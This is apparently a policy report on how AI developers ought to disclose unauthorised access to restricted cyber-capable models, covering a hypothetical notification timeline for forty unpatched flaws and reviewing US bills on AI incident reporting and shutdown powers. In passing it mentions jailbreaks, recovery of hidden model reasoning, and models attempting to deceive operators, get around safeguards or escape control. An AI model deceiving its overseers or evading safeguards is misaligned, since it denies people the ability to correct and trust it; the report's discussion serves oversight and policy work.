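The companies already manage something like coordinated disclosure informally. In July, for example, independent researchers warned three of them that outsiders could recover their models' hidden reasoning. By contrast, when Fable was jailbroken in June, officials heard of it almost at once, and there is no public sign of an agreed period for testing or fixing the problem. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks might help companies agree on how long such a period should be, but someone would still have to set the deadlines.

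### What changes when the problem is access

When someone gains unauthorised access to a restricted model, the developer can revoke the intruder's credentials in minutes, so there may be no need to wait for others to install a patch and little reason for a long embargo. It makes sense to stay quiet until the developer has closed the intruder's route, because others could use it. After that, the delay mostly protects the company's reputation. The exception is when the intruder got in through a flaw in someone else's login software or cloud service, which the developer should report to the vendor in the usual way.

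Defenders need to know that attackers may have gained a new capability. A hospital cannot patch an unknown flaw, but it can take administration pages off the internet and have staff ready to install updates. Attackers learn very little from a general warning if it does not name any products.

The makers of software with unpatched flaws need much more detail. A 90-day limit is a reasonable compromise when the finder and the vendor are probably the only people who know about a flaw. They are less likely to be the only ones if unauthorised users have had access to the model that found it, since those users could have run it on the same code. PHP2Shell shows that other people can learn of a flaw during an embargo, either through a leak or by finding it independently. Amazon saw an attack attempt four days before the patch and could not establish where the attacker had got the information.

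### Fourteen days of access and forty unpatched flaws

Suppose intruders use a restricted model from 1 to 14 June, and the developer finds out on 15 June. The developer's staff had already used the model to find 40 flaws in other companies' software. They reported all 40 to the makers on 20 May with a 90-day disclosure deadline of 18 August, and none has a patch yet. The logs show that the intruders asked about six of the affected products and that the model wrote working attacks on two of them.

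The developer should first close the accounts and save the logs. It could then send warnings in this order:

| Order | Recipient | What to tell them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contractor or cloud company the intruders came through | Which accounts they used, with a request to close them and keep all records | Within the first hour |
| 2 | Makers of the two products with working attacks | The attack, the flaw it uses and the dates of access | As soon as staff find the attacks in the logs |
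| 3 | CISA, the FBI and their counterparts abroad | Who got in and how, what the model can do and which makers are at risk | 15 June, before the log review is complete |
| 4 | Makers of the other four products | What the intruders asked and which reported flaws they may have found | 15 June |
| 5 | Makers of products with the remaining 34 flaws | That strangers had the model that found them | 16 June |
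| 6 | Other AI developers | The contractor's name and the method of entry | 16 June |
| 7 | Hospitals, power companies and other likely targets, through CISA and the ISACs | To prepare for urgent patches, without product names | 17 June |
| 8 | The public | An account of the access, then details of each flaw once it has a patch | Once the route is closed and the makers have had their warnings |

The order puts the people who can prevent the most harm first. Only the makers can patch the two products under immediate threat, so the developer should notify them before officials, but another member of staff can call CISA at the same time. If a newspaper learns of the access on 16 June, the developer should send the general warning immediately and still withhold the technical details.

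For the two flaws with working attacks, the developer should probably apply Project Zero's seven-day limit for exploited flaws. That would bring the deadline forward from 18 August to 22 June. There is no evidence that anyone has used the attacks, but strangers may already have copies. If the software makers cannot finish a patch in a week, they can at least tell users how to switch off the vulnerable feature.

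Applying the same limit to all 40 flaws would be a mistake. Small teams maintain much of the world's open-source software, and 40 urgent reports could delay the two most important patches. ENISA expects AI-generated reports to arrive faster than many organisations can check and fix them, according to Help Net Security. A rushed patch can also break the systems it is meant to protect, and attackers can study each patch once it is released. The makers of the software affected by the other 38 flaws should bring forward the date for those that an attacker could exploit over the internet and keep the August date for those that are harder to exploit.

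The plan depends on logs of the intruders' requests. Without them, the developer could not tell which six products the intruders had asked about, and would have to warn the makers of every product on its list on the first day. It should do the same if the intruders could have read the list, because reading it would have revealed all 40 flaws.

The same problem could have arisen in April, because some of the Firefox flaws that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview were presumably still unpatched when the Discord group gained access. Nothing suggests that the group looked for them. If it had, Mozilla would have needed to know while it was still deciding which flaws to fix first.

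## Bills and proposals that would require notification

No federal law clearly requires an AI developer to report unauthorised use of a restricted model. During 2026, members of Congress and Anthropic proposed laws on reporting AI incidents. Most of these would cover the theft of a model's weights, but only some would cover unauthorised use that doesn't involve copying the model.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but President Trump can still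 veto what they pass.

### S. 5601 and the Pentagon's suppliers

Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. The bill would require large AI suppliers to tell the Pentagon about known or suspected material security incidents involving their models, including espionage, theft and unauthorised access, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

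A supplier would normally give this information when it bids for a contract and recertify it at least every 90 days. The 72-hour limit applies only to something that presents an acute national security risk. The secretary of defence would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both chambers.

The Discord group's use of Mythos Preview was clearly unauthorised access. If it also counted as an acute risk, and Anthropic learned of it on 21 April, the company would have had to report it by 24 April. If it counted only as a material incident, the report might not have arrived until July.

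It is doubtful that Anthropic would have had to report. The requirement would cover only companies that have, or are seeking, Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. A company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. Anthropic easily meets the spending test. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic, but it may have committed much less. By April 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and in May it left Anthropic out of new agreements with eight other companies. An old contract might still count, depending on how the Pentagon valued it.

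If the Pentagon stopped buying from a developer, it could therefore lose that developer's reports, even though unauthorised access to the developer's models would be just as dangerous. The bill has been in the Senate Armed Services Committee since its introduction. A milder amendment, proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June, would have had the secretary issue voluntary guidance on insider threats to AI contractors.

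### The House reporting bill of 25 June

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to AI models that the Commerce Department decides are dangerous enough to cover. Their developers would have seven days to report after they know, or reasonably believe, that a reportable event has occurred, and less time if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill so that the government would have, in his words, "the information needed to act quickly" (quoted in PYMNTS: *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

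The bill's item on intrusions covers unauthorised access to model weights, their theft, and attempted thefts with a credible chance of success. It does not cover the April access, because the group only sent requests to the model. But Moran also included near misses, so a developer must report if a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it, for example because a user lacked the ability or intent to cause harm.

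One of the bill's examples of luck is a user without harmful intent, which closely describes the Discord group if its members were as harmless as they claimed. Anthropic could argue that hobbyists building websites were never reasonably likely to attack anyone, but the example would be almost useless if a lack of intent always made an incident unlikely. Anthropic would probably have had to report by 28 April if it learned of the access on 21 April, or by 21 April if it learned a week earlier.

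Developers would also have to report dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale. These reports would give officials a rough list of the most dangerous models, so the Commerce Department would have known about Mythos Preview before anyone reported unauthorised access to it.

The bill has been with the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 25 June, with no amendments on file, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

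### The FRONTIER Act and the draft it came from

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have required developers to report incidents to CAISI, with a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would also have displaced state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

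The two members turned one part of the draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and introduced it on 23 July. They cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, as the online post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. The 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

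The bill uses California's term "critical safety incident" but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control result in death or injury. In the earlier example, where a developer discovers on 10 May that someone copied its weights, the report would be due on 13 May, almost four months before California's deadline.

The FRONTIER Act probably would not have covered the April access, because it has no item for using a model without permission. The bill does not define "loss of control", which most naturally means a model escaping its operator, though someone could argue that Anthropic lost control of Mythos Preview when strangers began to use it. Adding words such as "or unauthorised use of a model withheld from general release" would close the gap. New York's legislature passed a similar provision in 2025, but the governor had it removed.

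Lau and colleagues summarise a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the copy of its record on LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

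### Anthropic's draft and Senator Cantwell's framework

Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. No deadline for developers has been made public. The draft borrows language from California's AI laws. If it copies California's definition of an incident, it would not have covered the April access.

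Under the draft, the government could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only if the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Other agencies would lose any power to suspend it. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that prevented another order like the one in June, though a judge's review would protect its competitors equally.

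Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, published a framework on 7 October. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to report incidents involving dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards or loss of control over agents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that they would have to report "promptly". Limiting who could use Mythos Preview was Anthropic's main safeguard against misuse, so its failure in April might count as a failure of a critical safeguard. The framework is not yet a bill, but Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair the committee from January.

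### How the proposals would have handled the April access

| Proposal | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Protection for the reporter | Power to act | April access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5601 | Security incidents, including unauthorised access | 72 hours if acute, otherwise at a bid or 90-day recertification | Pentagon | None reported | Its power as a customer | Yes, if Anthropic was a covered supplier |
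| AI Incident Reporting Act | Access to weights, dangerous capabilities or behaviour, near misses | 7 days, less if urgent | Commerce | Strong limits on use in court and by regulators | Subpoenas, corrective orders, fines | Probably, as a near miss |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Access to weights, loss of control, deception, catastrophic harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent injury | Commerce, or law enforcement for imminent injury | Restricted access to reports | Emergency orders, fines | Probably not |
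| Great American AI Act draft | Safety incidents | 15 days | CAISI | None reported | Fines | Probably not, if defined as in the FRONTIER Act |
| Anthropic's draft | Major safety incidents | Not public for developers | Commerce | Whistleblower protection | A court order to halt a model | Probably not, if defined as in California |
| Cantwell's framework | Safety and security incidents | "Promptly" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Arguable, as a failed safeguard |

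Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act of 23 July, is mainly about the power to respond. The bill, from Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require developers to be able to shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report on the website of Lieu's office.

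A shutdown order would have added little in April because Anthropic could revoke the intruders' access itself. Such an order would also have no effect on stolen weights.

The FRONTIER Act would instead give this power to the commerce secretary. The secretary could restrict one group of users or one channel of access rather than a whole model, and a provisional order would expire after 45 days. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes this power as the only way any federal official could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, two departments would have conflicting authority over the same decision. The secretary could not use the power in response to a small intrusion with no sign of catastrophe, even if it was reported promptly.

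### Near misses, definitions and sharing between countries

Researchers have proposed several improvements that Congress could add to any of these bills, including a common definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD counts only events that led to harm. They see little problem with researchers classifying incidents differently, but conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine who must report what.

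Sidhu and colleagues also point out that other high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They cite a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase that treats near misses as incidents and sets out standard parts for a report, including the type of event, the severity of harm, technical data and the people affected. A report on the April access would have recorded almost no harm, but its technical data could have shown another developer how the contractors got in.

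The bills and proposals leave open whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. If officials treated each login by the Discord group as an incident, Anthropic might have had to file hundreds of reports. It would be more sensible to treat two weeks of use through one route as a single incident, with an update if the developer found another route.

The World Internet Conference recommends coordinated reporting and joint responses across borders, and found particularly clear gaps in how countries exchange information and rehearse together. However, it defines an AI incident as an event that has already had consequences such as injury or property loss. A country that adopted this definition would need a separate category for near misses like the April access.

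Distrust is a harder obstacle. Staff of Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax contributed to the conference's report, and Anthropic has accused Alibaba and MiniMax of copying its models. Anthropic is unlikely to want to tell either company about a way into a restricted model that still works. Cantwell proposes sharing information with allies and having a secure line to China for serious emergencies, which seems more realistic. Governments could share the lessons of an incident more widely once the developer has closed the route.

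### Would officials receive too many trivial reports?

This objection applies most strongly to the AI Incident Reporting Act. Its list of reportable incidents includes a model's attempts to deceive operators or get around safeguards, which may happen often in ordinary use. Reports of these attempts could make a report of unauthorised access easy to miss.

The number of reports would probably be manageable under the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI told California of more than 80 losses of control during testing. Even if five developers each reported that many in a year, officials would have about 400 reports to read. CISA expected more than 200,000 by 2033 under the 2022 Act. Commerce could limit the number under Moran's bill by choosing the covered models carefully and letting developers report repeated, minor behaviour together. Reports of unauthorised use of a restricted model should remain a separate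 category, and officials should read them immediately.

### Leaks and self-incrimination

A report on an intrusion may explain how to repeat it, so every additional reader adds some risk. Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours in the most serious cases. The FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general choose to receive incident reports. The Washington Examiner reported that industry critics had already objected to the data-sharing requirements in the Great American AI Act.

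Legislators could meet much of this concern by limiting what the first notice contains. An official deciding whether to warn hospitals needs to know what the model can do and whether the route used to access it is still open, but does not need a working attack program. The developer could give technical details only to the people fixing the flaw.

The fear of self-incrimination is more serious because American companies have no constitutional privilege against it. Moran's bill does the most to address this fear. Litigants and prosecutors could not use a report as evidence against the company that sent it, and no government could use the information to regulate or punish that company. All of them could still pursue the underlying misconduct using independently obtained evidence.

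The protection has a large exception, because agencies could still use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. They need that power to respond to an intrusion, but the exception would not reassure a developer that fears a sudden shutdown like the one in June.

The FRONTIER Act's section on incident reports limits who can read them but does not bar officials from using them in court. An attorney general who chose to receive the reports could also sue over violations of that section. After California's lawsuit against OpenAI, developers would probably take that possibility seriously. Trahan could copy the protections from Moran's bill without weakening the duty to report.

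### Duplicate reports and stricter state laws

If Congress passed all three bills and the 2022 Act's rule took effect, a covered developer could have to file five reports within a week of discovering that someone had copied its weights. If it discovered the copying on 10 May, it would have to notify CISA and Commerce by 13 May, and also the Pentagon if the risk was acute. The EU's code would require a report by 15 May, and Moran's bill would require a second report to Commerce by 17 May.

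The reporting duties would overlap, which is a reason to adopt a shared form rather than to drop notification. All the recipients would want the dates, how access was gained and the developer's response. Moran's bill already directs Commerce to minimise duplication, and Congress could let one report satisfy every federal duty.

Many companies would like Congress to override state rules as well. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argues for a consistent national standard. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. But only a few states have laws on incident reporting by frontier developers, so overriding those laws would remove little of the overall burden.

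As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reporting, a clause its sponsors aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Act would be stricter than California's law on stolen weights, but it would stop states from closing the gap exposed in April by requiring reports of unauthorised use. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, made a similar objection to even a temporary ban, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

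Trahan's outline would let stronger state laws remain in force. This "floor preemption" is a better answer to the April problem, but somebody must decide which law is stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises this difficulty. A state law might cover unauthorised use but allow 15 days for notification, while the federal law covered only weights and allowed 72 hours, so each would be more protective in one respect. Congress could avoid the dispute by comparing the laws one incident at a time.

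### The case for voluntary reporting and the lesson from aviation

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that penalties destroy the trust that fast warnings depend on. An engineer who trusts the official she reports to can call within an hour, admit that she does not yet know what happened and ask for help. If the call could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers will want to check the facts first. Companies have also shared warnings when the law did not require it, as Anthropic did after the 2025 espionage campaign.

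The best support for this argument comes from aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no such power, took over the collection of reports in 1976. Before sharing a report, NASA removes names and other identifying details. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

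Reporting to this programme protects a pilot only because the FAA can otherwise punish the violation, so the programme does not show that reporting works best without penalties. Airlines must also notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents, and confidential reporting supplements that duty.

Anonymous reporting also suits AI companies less well than pilots. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are thousands of them, but a report about Mythos Preview would clearly be about Anthropic. Other companies can learn from an anonymous report that arrives after ten days, but it comes too late to help them stop an intruder. The strongest evidence for a duty to notify is that OpenAI, which had no such duty, did not tell any law enforcement agency about the 2023 theft of its secrets.

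Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would all send reports to the Commerce Department, which ordered the June restrictions and houses CAISI. Congress could instead have a body without power over developers collect confidential reports of near misses, while still requiring companies to notify an agency that can act when someone gains unauthorised access.

The confidential channel would most help individual workers, such as a contractor who noticed in April that an API key gave access to Mythos Preview but feared losing his job if he admitted trying the key.
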